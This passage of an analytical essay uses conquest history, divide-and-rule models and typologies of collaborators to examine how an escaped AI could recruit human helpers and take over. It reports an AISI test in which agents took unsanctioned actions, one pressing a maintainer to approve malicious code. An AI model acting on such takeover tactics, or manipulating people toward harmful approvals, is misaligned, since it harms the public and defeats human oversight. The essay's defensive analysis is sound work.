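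Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the place and is only somewhat better armed and more cunning than its opponents. An AI might therefore succeed without miraculous weapons if it had better software for drones, hacking and propaganda. He suggests imagining a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat the humans who oppose them. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to suppress the rest.

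The conquerors were divided as well. Cortés fought the men who came to arrest him, Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards, and Afonso's enemies included Portuguese traitors. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited these quarrels to win. He thinks it was partly because the invaders were more cunning and partly because they were "presumably" united in the ways that mattered. He expects AIs to likewise conquer the world even while competing fiercely with each other.

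The word "presumably" leaves much unexplained. One possible explanation is that a Spaniard who fell out with Cortés could usually do better by joining another Spaniard than by joining the Aztecs, because only the Spanish crown could pardon him or confirm his title to land. The conquistadors' example can't establish whether AIs would have a similar reason to prefer each other to humans.

Restall counts the story that 500 Spaniards toppled an empire among the myths of the conquest, and Carballo calls it a "blatant falsehood" because it leaves out tens of thousands of native fighters, guides and translators. Kokotajlo mentions these allies and says diplomacy was crucial, but his comparison of Cortés's 500 men with an empire of millions suggests that a tiny force beat a huge one. The battle was between two large armies, and a Tlaxcaltec commander in 1521 could reasonably have thought that his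 people had won it with some useful foreign help. It is harder to explain how the foreigners, about one in a hundred of the victors, came to rule the country afterwards.

Part of the explanation is that the Spaniards left much of the old order in place. In the first years most of them didn't speak the local languages, so they worked through native nobles and took over existing systems of tribute and labour. They also took their allies along to the next war. Pedro de Alvarado invaded highland Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of Nahuas (speakers of the Aztecs' language). Two rival Maya peoples there had each already sent ambassadors to the Spaniards. Alvarado and his successors used each against the other, and sometimes attacked both.

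### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and measles, while people in the Americas had none. According to an Oxford University Press summary, native populations fell by up to 90 per cent, largely because of European diseases. If an epidemic had already destroyed a society's chain of command, we could learn little from its conquest about how a healthy society would fare.

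Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three history books. He also argues that disease doesn't explain Afonso's success, because Afonso succeeded without a plague. The reply has some force, though better ships probably account for much of that success, and Afonso only wanted ports, since holding a fort on the coast of India is much easier than ruling India.

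The 90 per cent figure can also mislead, because it describes a population decline over roughly a century. Smallpox reached central Mexico before the siege of Tenochtitlan and killed Moctezuma's successor, but it also killed the Spaniards' allies. Disease may have mattered most by making people less able to work together. In the Inca empire, a disease, possibly smallpox, seems to have killed Atahualpa's father and his chosen heir in the 1520s. The civil war over the succession was still dividing the empire when Pizarro arrived.

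Disease and division are therefore partly the same explanation. An AI takeover would look more like the conquest of Peru if it happened during a pandemic or a war between great powers, and an AI might be able to cause such a crisis itself.

### What the Tlaxcaltecs could betray

According to Carballo, people in Mexico who wanted to credit native fighters with their part in the war created a second myth, in which the allies, especially the Tlaxcaltecs, were "traitors" to their people. He rejects this too, because there was no native side to betray in 1519. The Tlaxcaltecs were one people among many, and those who fought the Aztecs were being loyal to Tlaxcala against its enemies.

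The Tlaxcaltecs also misjudged what kind of alliance they were making. In their region, a victorious city-state usually taxed the places it defeated and left their politics and religion alone, but Spain was beginning to build an empire that it controlled directly. Carballo thinks this is why native allies expected a different outcome from helping. The Tlaxcaltecs did argue for semi-autonomous status as an "Indian Republic", and partly kept it for the rest of the century. To support their case, they told the king they had been loyal from the start. Their illustrated history shows local people giving Cortés turkeys at the first meeting, while an Otomi map of the same events shows horsemen beheading people.

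Nobody in 1519 had any reason to see all the peoples of the Americas as one group, but Spanish rule later gave them a reason to. Lumen Learning's *Indigenous Efforts Against Colonialism* describes how New Spain placed the entire indigenous population at the bottom of a racial hierarchy. "Indian" then became a category with legal consequences. This gave Tlaxcaltecs and Aztecs an important common interest, but only after they had lost the war in which it would have been most useful.

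Humans could repeat this mistake. If state A used an AI to defeat state B, A's citizens would have no reason to feel that they had betrayed humanity. They would be fighting a familiar enemy, and they might expect the AI to behave like any other ally. They might learn only later that it treated all humans alike. Unlike the peoples of Mexico in 1519, people today already think of humans as one kind, and many have heard warnings about AI. But the Tlaxcaltecs faced a pressing danger next door, so even an accurate warning of what Spanish rule would be like in 1550 might not have changed their minds.

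### How one offer defeats resistance

The Aztecs and Tlaxcaltecs were enemies before the Spanish arrived, but divide and rule can also work on people who all want the same thing. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004) uses this to explain how rulers who rob an entire country stay in power, even though its people could depose them by cooperating.

In a simple version with invented numbers, two provinces, A and B, each grow 10 units of food a year, and the ruler takes 6 from each. If both rebel, he falls, and each province keeps its whole harvest except for 1 unit lost to the rebellion in the first year. One province can't succeed alone. The ruler announces that if either province proposes a rebellion, he will take its entire harvest. He will take nothing from the other province that year and will give it 2 units of the seized food.

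| What happens this year | A has | B has | The ruler has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes a rebellion | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A proposes and B joins | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A proposes and B takes the offer | 0 | 12 | 8 |

If A proposes a rebellion, B gets 12 by refusing and 9 by joining, so it refuses. A expects this and doesn't propose one, and B keeps quiet for the same reason. Each province ends up with 4 instead of the 9 it could have had by rebelling together, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

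B chooses differently if it looks further ahead. Suppose the ruler goes back to taking 6 from each province the following year. Over two years, B gets 16 by taking the offer and 19 by rebelling, so it rebels. The ruler could raise B's two-year total to 24 by giving it all of A's harvest, but over three years B would get 28 from that offer and 29 from rebelling. Such offers work best on people who need something now, such as a government about to lose a war or an election. They also work better when the ruler can pay more, and an AI that produced much of the world's wealth could pay a great deal.

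Besides bribes, *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) analyses penalties for people who cooperate with each other and the sabotage of their communications.

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) tested some of these ideas on students who played for money. In each group of three, a leader could take 6 from one player. Half of that was destroyed, and from the rest the leader could keep 2 and give 1 to the third player as a bribe. The robbery failed only if the victim and the third player both paid to resist. The analysis covers 522 people.

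Playing together repeatedly helped players protect each other, but leaders still used divide and rule at least half the time. Leaders also learned to punish bribed players who resisted. In one set of games where the leader kept robbing people, nine began with only the bribed player resisting, and in eight of those the leader made that player the next victim. Bribed players resisted more often when the researchers hid from the leader which player had resisted.

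Private messages helped a good deal. The two players could tell each other whether they intended to resist, though the messages weren't binding, and what the bribed player said mattered most. The results suggest that humans facing an AI would benefit from being able to talk and resist without the AI knowing who had said or done what, which would be difficult if the AI ran the networks they used. But the players were students risking a few dollars, so the results don't show what a frightened government would do.

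A conqueror doesn't always gain by setting people against each other. Duck of Minerva describes a working paper in which the political scientist Brenton Kenkel models a conqueror who takes tribute from several groups. Each group divides its effort between work, resistance and fighting the others. When the groups fight each other, they resist less, so the conqueror can demand a larger share, but they also produce less. In the model, the lost production usually outweighs the larger share, so the conqueror would usually prefer a united population. But if divisions already exist, the conqueror gains by exploiting them.

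The exception is a country with rich natural resources and unproductive people, where the conqueror loses little if the people fight each other. An AI might see the whole world this way. Once machines could do the work people do, it would care about land, minerals and energy, and it would lose little from a war between humans unless the war damaged those resources.

### Peoples without an emperor

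Division can also protect people. The Araucanians, many of whose descendants call themselves Mapuche, lived in what is now Chile. They were independent chieftaincies with a common language, according to Epic World History's *Araucanian Indians* (2012). The Inca had only limited influence over them. When Spaniards first invaded in the 1530s, within a few years of capturing the Inca emperor Atahualpa, the Araucanians had no equivalent ruler to capture.

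| People | Government | First major Spanish attack | End of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs | Empire with a capital and many subject cities | 1519 | 1521 |
| Incas | Empire with one ruler, in a civil war | 1532 | 1572 |
| Maya | Many small states | 1520s | 1697, for the last kingdom |
| Araucanians | Independent chieftaincies | 1530s | Late nineteenth century |
| Taíno of Hispaniola | Several chiefs | 1490s | Mostly by about 1504 |

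Atahualpa was a valuable prisoner because Pizarro could use him to give orders to an empire. A captured Araucanian chief could give orders only to his own followers, and an invader who made peace with one chief still had to deal with the next. The Aztec empire, by contrast, had a ruler and a capital for Cortés to seize, and many subjects who would help him. World History Encyclopedia's *The Iberian Conquest of the Americas* calls the empire a fragile confederation, with frustrated leaders who were ready to change sides.

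The Taíno had no emperor either, but they fell within about a decade, so lacking one was not enough to prevent conquest. The Araucanians also lived far from the centres of Spanish power and had time to learn. They quickly took up horses and European weapons and became skilled at raiding Spanish settlements, according to the Library of Congress' *Precolumbian Civilizations*. Further north, nomadic peoples with horses also stayed free for much of the colonial period.

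A wider comparison points the other way. *Who was colonized and when* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) examined which non-European countries became colonies of Western European powers. Societies with a longer history of states and farming, and with better technology in 1500, were less likely to be colonised. An earlier version, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), also found that distance from Europe, disease and latitude helped to explain the pattern. On average, then, having a state seems to have been an advantage, or at least to have gone with other advantages. The two findings are compatible, because a state can raise an army and buy cannons to protect its ruler, but if an invader gains control of him, the same state will carry out the invader's orders.

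### What carries over to AI

The Incas illustrate the risk of giving humanity a stronger central authority, which some people hope would make it safer from AI. If one world body controlled every data centre and every army, an AI that captured that body, or that its leaders trusted too much, would control them all.

Dividing power among governments makes it much harder for an AI to capture them all, but much easier for it to gain a first territory. Suppose the world has ten separate governments, and an AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of capturing each one. Its chance of capturing all ten is about one in ten million, against one in five for a single world government. But if the AI needs only one friendly territory for a headquarters, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala, its chance of getting at least one is about 89 per cent.

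Governments can reduce one of these dangers without fully accepting the other. Ten governments could agree to warn each other and act together against an escaped AI, while each kept its own off-switches and chain of command. But if all ten relied on the same firm's model for advice, their risks of capture wouldn't be independent of each other, and that one model might end up controlling them all.

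The Araucanians' main advantage may not be available to humans. They had generations to learn how the Spaniards fought, and horses didn't improve much in that time. AI systems could improve faster than governments learn to deal with them. But news travels much better now. Atahualpa seems to have known nothing of Moctezuma's capture thirteen years earlier, and was captured in a very similar way. A modern government could hear of an AI's treachery within hours, if someone noticed it and the reports were believable. Humans also build the AIs and can test them beforehand, an advantage that people in Mexico didn't have with Cortés.

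The conquistadors needed local people both to win the war and to work for them afterwards. This gave the Tlaxcaltecs something to bargain with long after 1521, and it gave the Spaniards a reason to keep their subjects alive. An AI that could make more copies of itself and build robots might need human allies only at the beginning. Humans would then have the most influence while the AI was still weak. Cortés was in that position in the summer of 1520, when he was easiest to refuse but probably didn't look like the greatest danger in Mexico.

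## People who would help an AI takeover, and why

An AI that had just escaped from its developer could write software and send emails, but it couldn't carry a server, sign a lease in its own name or walk into a bank. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit human allies, much as Cortés did in Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcaltecs knew whom they were fighting for, but some of the people who help an AI might not. If a collaborator is anyone who helps an AI takeover, knowingly or not, the term includes a general who hopes to become president as well as a courier who is just making his deliveries.

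### Officials and believers in occupied France

In 1968 the scholar Stanley Hoffmann distinguished two kinds of collaboration with Nazi Germany. EHNE, a digital encyclopedia of European history, describes the first as *state collaboration*, which came from necessity. The French government at Vichy cooperated to maintain public order and keep the economy running, which the Germans also wanted. It also hoped for gains such as keeping French territory intact. The second was *collaborationism*, in which individuals helped the Nazis because they agreed with them.

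The Germans generally preferred to keep existing officials in charge, rather than extremists, as long as the officials cooperated and maintained order. An AI might well make the same choice, because one manager who keeps a power station running could be more useful to it than a thousand people who long to be ruled by machines.

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, it demanded more food, weapons and workers from its partners, while resistance movements grew. According to EHNE, the elites who had helped out of necessity gradually withdrew their support or cooperated less effectively, and collaborationists took their place.

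Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*, warns that the line between the two kinds isn't clear-cut. Many of the most extreme collaborators thought they were acting as patriots, and someone who helped an AI out of conviction might likewise believe she was serving humanity. The Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk separated "useful" from "harmful" collaboration, but one act can be both, as when a manager who keeps a power station running supplies both the hospitals and the AI's servers.

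Lemmes counts cooperation with an occupier as collaboration only if it is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond finding a way to live alongside them. That rule is sensible for judging people after a war, but it leaves out the courier, whose help would be just as useful to an AI as help from someone who believes in its cause.

### Old quarrels

People also choose sides in a war for reasons that have little to do with the war. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gives dozens of examples in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* (2003). During the Japanese occupation of the Philippines, the faction that had lost the previous local election on the island of Leyte supported the guerrillas, because the Japanese had drafted the winners into serving them. A historian traced the 1942 assassinations of eight prominent men in the Philippine province of Iloilo to prewar election rivalries. More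 recently, Afghan factions accused their rivals of belonging to the Taliban or al-Qaeda so that the US Air Force would bomb them.

Someone could help an AI in the same spirit. Suppose an AI runs a town and wants to know who has been damaging its servers. A shopkeeper who hates the AI might still name the competitor across the street. If the AI believed him, it might make enemies of people who had been leaving it alone. Kalyvas stresses that local people often manipulate the powers they appear to serve.

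He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that nobody can yet say how common these motives are. He also rejects the idea that civil wars are merely collections of private feuds. The Guatemalan town of San Pedro had religious and political rivalries for decades without killings. Two researchers who studied the later violence blamed the army, which had recruited agents and spies who exploited those rivalries.

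If this is right, public warnings about AI would do little to discourage some collaborators, because their reasons for helping would be unrelated to their beliefs about AI. A local court that people trusted to settle their disputes might discourage them more.

### Seven kinds of helper

Hoffmann's distinction and Kalyvas's examples suggest sorting helpers by what they want and what they know. One person can belong to several groups or move between them.

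| Helper | What the AI gains | What would end the help | Has the person changed sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting: has no idea that the job helps an AI takeover | Errands, premises, routine approvals | Finding out | No |
| Paid: wants the money and asks few questions | Physical work, a name on a contract | A better offer, or fear of prison | Only if they know the plan, and while the pay lasts |
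| Deceived: knows about the AI but is wrong about its aims | Access, and a good word with colleagues | The truth, if they believe it | They joined a plan, but not the real one |
| Threatened: fears what the AI will do to them | Passwords, silence | Protection from the threat | They act with the AI against their own interest |
| Ambitious: wants power or rank | Troops, laws, official orders | Suspicion that the AI will drop them | Yes, though they may lose by it |
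| Resigned: expects the AI to win | Offices and factories that keep working | Signs that it could lose | Hardly; they obey but don't join |
| Convinced: thinks the AI should win | Risky, unpaid help for years | A change of mind | Yes |

All of these people still belong to humanity as a category. They can't leave humanity as a collective agent because it isn't one, although a minister who helps an AI may bring a government along. The last column therefore depends on the other two senses of a side, common interest and coalition.

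A person can join an AI's coalition without coming to share its interests. A clerk who gives an AI a password because it has threatened her family has joined about as much as a conscript joins an army. She adjusts what she does to suit its plan, but she would still be better off if the plan failed. The courier shares her interest in stopping the takeover and hasn't joined the coalition. Only the convinced have clearly both joined the AI and come to share its interests, and the ambitious have done both only if the AI keeps its promises.

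### Work for hire

An AI with money can already find people who say they will work for it. The website RentAHuman presents itself as a place where AI agents can hire humans. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site claimed 539,000 registered workers on 20 February 2026 but had only 303 open listings. That is about one listing for every 1,800 workers, though some listings had room for several people.

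The site therefore has too few jobs for the people offering to work. Futurism reports that Reece Rogers, a writer for *Wired*, offered his services there for $20 an hour, when the default rate was $50, and received no messages. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, humans write some of the requests, and others look like nonsense meant to feed the hype about AI agents.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings found on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 779 advertised actual tasks. Just under half of the tasks required physical action, and 31 per cent required proof of identity. RentAHuman labels some requesters as agents or bots, and 75 per cent of their listings required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of listings from requesters labelled human. The sample wasn't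 random, the labels could be wrong, and the listings don't show whether anyone completed the tasks.

These figures suggest that willing workers are plentiful and that AI agents have so far made little use of them. But registering on a website commits nobody to anything, and most of those half a million people would presumably refuse a job they knew was part of a takeover.

The law also makes it harder for an AI to hire someone. An AI agent has no legal identity, so someone else has to be the party to any contract it arranges. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the website itself. An escaped AI that wanted an enforceable lease would need a person or firm to hold it. The landlord would be more comfortable with this arrangement, but the police could question the leaseholder.

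### How persuasive AI is

An AI could not recruit some helpers with money alone and would have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at changing minds, in four experiments covering nearly 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI or a human persuader that typically lasted about 14 minutes.

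The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2.

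In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Experienced fundraising canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come largely from how much it can write. When the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. These findings make it less likely that telling deceived helpers the truth would win them back.

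The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on the same people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Persuasive skill could greatly benefit an AI that needed someone to do one thing today, but an AI that needed an ally for a year would have to keep persuading them.

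The experiments also required very little of participants, who had volunteered for paid online studies. Giving away a few pence is very different from risking prison. Nobody has measured how many people an AI could persuade to commit a serious crime, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a real person to approve something harmful, though no one had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a hacking challenge, and had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

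In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It pressed a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

A maintainer who approved the code believing it was harmless would have helped the agent unknowingly. The agent needed only a routine approval, and the maintainer's opinion of AI would have made no difference.

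The agent was trying to pass its test and had no plan to take over anything. AISI can't say how far the agent believed the people it dealt with were real. The account is also AISI's own. The institute declined interview requests from Scientific American, but it intends to have METR do an independent review.

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but AISI warns that several of the agents' attempts nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance stopped them where no reliable technical barrier existed. An agent can also ask more than one person. If each of 50 maintainers independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse is only about 8 per cent. The maintainers would do better if the first to become suspicious warned the others.

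### Ambition and resignation

Ambitious helpers could give an AI things that a courier can't, such as a government contract or command of a regiment. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might begin inside an AI firm. An AI wins the staff's trust with useful scientific ideas, then helps its allies argue that they should have more power and that colleagues who want stricter safety measures can't be trusted. The allies might think they were only winning an office dispute, in which case they would be both ambitious and deceived. Their dispute would resemble the private quarrels that Kalyvas describes in civil wars.

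As the coalition model showed, an ambitious helper such as a general has good reason to worry about being expelled later, and the best time to remind him of this is while the AI still needs him.

People who are resigned to an AI's victory mostly help it by obeying. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, reviews research related to what he calls the control-collaboration model. Roughly, the model predicts that civilians tend to cooperate with whichever armed group firmly controls the place where they live, whatever they think of its cause. An AI could therefore gain many more helpers after taking a territory than while taking it.

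Resignation can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a hundred officials all dislike the AI, but each will refuse its orders only if at least half of the others do. If they all expect the others to obey, they all obey, and the AI governs. If they all expect the others to refuse, they all refuse, and the AI may be unable to govern. A public refusal by someone they respect might therefore do more than many private complaints, because it could change what they expect of each other.

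### How many people can keep a secret

A takeover may need only a few human helpers, as is often said, but any person who knows about the plan might refuse to help, or might help for a while and then report it. The table is based on the assumption that each person decides independently.

| Who knows or helps | Chance that each informs | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 knowing helpers | 5 per cent | 77 per cent |
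| 20 knowing helpers | 5 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 20 knowing helpers | 10 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 20 knowing helpers and 20 people who refused | 5 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 20 knowing helpers and 20 people who refused | 5 per cent for helpers, 20 per cent for refusers | 0.4 per cent |
| 20 unwitting helpers | 0.5 per cent | 90 per cent |

The people who refuse to help an AI takeover matter more than those who agree. An AI that needs 20 accomplices will probably have to ask more than 20 people, and those who refuse will have learned something alarming. They have little reason to fear the police, since they have done nothing wrong, but they may have much to fear from the AI.

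Unwitting helpers pose much less of this risk because they have no secret to reveal, although one of them might notice something odd. In the case of the two states and three firms, the landlord with the prompt new client could mention him to a friend in the police. But people will do only so much without asking why, and the more unusual the request, the sooner a helper stops being unwitting.

The claim that a few helpers would be enough is strongest for a takeover that relies on ordinary services and perhaps five well-placed people who know the truth. It is much weaker for one that needs a hundred knowing accomplices, because if each has a 5 per cent chance of informing, the chance that none of them does is below 1 per cent. Better robots would reduce the number of accomplices needed. The AI also has to keep the secret only until it is strong enough to win openly.

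Helpers' decisions to inform may not be independent, either. Members of a close group of believers might all keep quiet, while one arrest could lead paid helpers to compete for leniency. Informing also works only if the authorities act on it. If they acted on only half of all reports, 20 knowing helpers would escape trouble about 60 per cent of the time instead of 36.

This last problem may be the easiest to fix. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some employees are worried about the AI but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a government hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and regular interviews with employees of the leading AI firms. Such interviews might have reached the engineer at firm X who noticed something odd and kept quiet.

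## Advocates of AI rights and of human replacement

Some people might help an AI takeover because they think the AI should win. But people who sympathise with AIs are a broader group, which includes people who miss a chatbot and lawyers who want AIs to be able to own property. Most of the group don't want AIs to replace humanity, and some are trying to prevent it.

### Four kinds of sympathy

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some described GPT-4o as a friend or partner, while others preferred the way it wrote. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The protesters were attached to one model and often disliked its successor, so they were hardly taking the side of AI in general.

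Other people think AIs may deserve moral consideration, meaning that what happens to an AI could matter for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AIs could realistically be conscious in the near future, and that firms should prepare for this. People can hold this view without enjoying the company of chatbots, and it can even be a reason not to build AIs. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because he feared it would create suffering on a huge scale.

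A third group wants legal rights for AIs as a route to peace, in order to protect humans. Salib and Goldstein, for example, propose letting AIs make contracts and own property. The AIs don't need feelings for this to work, just as a company doesn't need them to own a building.

Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity.

| Group | What they want | Does it depend on AIs having experiences? | Human replacement |
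|---|---|---|---|
| Users attached to a model | Their model back | No | Not something they ask for |
| People concerned about AI welfare | AIs that don't suffer | Usually | Not something they ask for |
| Supporters of legal rights as a route to peace | Contracts and property for AIs | No | What they hope to prevent |
| Successionists | AI to inherit the world | They disagree | Welcome or acceptable |

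In the case of the two states and three firms, suppose state A recaptures ten thousand of the escaped copies and plans to delete them. A user who has talked to X's model every night for two years wants it back. Someone concerned about AI welfare asks whether deletion would harm the copies, and might accept storing them instead. A supporter of legal rights points out that AIs expecting deletion have good reason to fight, and suggests offering them terms. Only the successionist sees the chance that the copies might replace us as a reason to let them go, and even she may doubt that these copies deserve to replace us.

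People can move between groups. AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit writes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that some GPT-4o personas already persuade people to give them resources, to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. But someone who campaigns for AI rights because she loves a chatbot does not necessarily accept human extinction.

Sympathy for AIs also seems to be common alongside fear of them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found more public concern for the treatment of sentient AIs than its research team or a group of forecasters had predicted. In a supplementary 2023 survey, 47.9 per cent of participants agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 72.4 per cent called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world.

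### Successionism in its own texts

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionists their favourite comparison in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he likened humans to the aged parents of machines. He predicted that machines would surpass people in every way, and that humans would live off the machines' work for a while and then fade away. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his claim that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing their own replacements. This did not alarm Moravec, because he thought of the machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

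In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a future run by digital minds, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Philosophers had mostly used the word for discounting the suffering of animals because they aren't human. Musk has told the story many times, but a remark in a private argument is weak evidence of Page's considered views.

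The computer scientist Richard Sutton has stated his position more fully. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on training machines through rewards, says AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist, as Truthdig reports. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, he gave four reasons to think that succession by AIs or by augmented humans is inevitable:

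- no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world
- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works
- they won't stop at human-level intelligence
- over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power

Sutton argues that a divided humanity can't agree to prevent succession, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting it. But states don't need a world government to agree on one particular danger, as they did on the ozone layer. And even if succession can't be stopped, that doesn't make it good. Trying to prevent it would be futile, but people might still reasonably regret it or try to delay it by a century.

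Dan Faggella, a market researcher who writes about AI, asks what kind of AI would deserve to inherit the world. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, that humanity carries it like a torch, and that AI might be able to carry it much further.

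Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with staff from think tanks that shape American AI policy. A researcher from a major AI company said he was "okay with" humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and in some sense the human spirit would live on. Others hoped to merge with machines. Not everyone there agreed with Faggella. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool.

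According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Faggella is open to digital beings replacing us but explicitly opposes tormenting or destroying humans, which makes his position milder than some others. The same paper describes Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that worshipped a god based on AI. People who worship an AI don't have to want it to replace humanity, since that would leave nobody to worship it.

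### De Garis's war

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a major war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects. One camp, the Cosmists, would want to build them and would accept the risk that artilects might wipe us out. The other camp, the Terrans, would think no machine was worth that risk. De Garis expected the war late this century and thought it would kill billions, partly because he extrapolated from the rising death tolls of past wars and assumed much better weapons.

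In de Garis's forecast, the Terrans attack before an artilect is built, because afterwards it would be too strong to fight. The war is therefore entirely between humans, even though it is about AI. De Garis himself leaned towards the Cosmists, even though he thought they would help to cause the war.

The forecast requires two large, organised camps that care more about artilects than about country, religion or money, and no such camps exist yet. The firms and states building advanced AI mostly want profits, security or an advantage over rivals, and few of their leaders would call themselves Cosmists. AI may also advance too fast for mass movements to form and arm themselves. It is easier to imagine a smaller conflict, in which state B might bomb state A's data centres to stop A from building a superintelligence, and some people in A might secretly be relieved.

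### Merging, handing over and dying out

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) distinguishes AI successionists, who would let newly built AIs displace us, from people who want to become posthuman themselves. The second group might enhance their brains, merge with machines or copy their minds into computers. Torres thinks that focusing on AI successionism hides how common this second ambition is in Silicon Valley.

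Some of these people expect ordinary humans to live alongside posthumans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it wholly implausible, because biological humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. Torres may be right, but people who hold the coexistence view don't hope for human extinction, even if their prediction is badly wrong.

Others would let AIs govern humans but not replace them. *Against Against Handover*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this "handoverism" and contrasts it with "true successionism", in which AIs kill humans or override their interests. The essay argues that a government exists to provide services, so people might do well to let an aligned AI provide them. In one example, an AI that can't lie and wants only to serve the public runs for president against four human politicians.

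The essay also gives the risk of a coup as a reason to hand over some control to AIs. Obedient AI soldiers would make a coup easier, so it might be safer to have ones that are loyal to democracy itself. The country's freedom would then ultimately depend on the values of its AIs. This could protect people from a general who attempted a coup, but it could leave them with no protection if the AIs' training had gone wrong.

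A handover that most people voted for wouldn't be an AI takeover, because it wouldn't be against their will. It could still lead to one if the AIs later stopped serving the voters and nobody could remove them. But a voter who chooses an AI president to get cheaper hospitals and honest courts has a very different aim from someone who wants AI to replace humanity.

### The argument from value

The main argument for successionism is that a future in which AIs replaced us could be better than one in which we survived. Its first premise is that value, such as happiness or rich experience, is what matters morally, whichever species has it. Its second is that AIs could have much more of it than humans, because they could be far more numerous, live in places that would kill us and perhaps feel kinds of bliss that we can't.

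The first step is appealing because it resembles arguments many people already accept. Skin colour doesn't affect how much a person's pain matters, and many people would say the same about an animal's species. Successionists ask why being made of silicon should matter either.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, replies that value is always value *to someone*, and that humans are valuable to humans. A successionist can answer that conscious AIs' lives would also be valuable to those AIs. This is a good answer if such AIs already exist, but a weaker reason to create them. An AI that is never built loses nothing, whereas eight billion living people would lose a great deal by being replaced.

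The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Philosophers who add up the happiness in the world, whoever has it, reject that neutrality. But even without AI, their view would seem to count in favour of painlessly killing everyone in a town and replacing them with a larger and happier population, which most people would call mass murder. Successionists can avoid this problem by insisting that nobody be killed, but then they can support only a succession in which humans live out their lives and choose not to have children.

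The second step depends on whether AIs have experiences, which is hard to tell, and an AI's own testimony is poor evidence either way. Humans have described pain so often that a model trained on their writing can describe it convincingly. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the term "gaming problem" for AIs' ability to reproduce the behaviour we would normally treat as evidence of feeling, whether or not they feel anything. Kulveit adds that firms often instruct models to deny being conscious, while personas that claim to be conscious can spread by winning people's protection.

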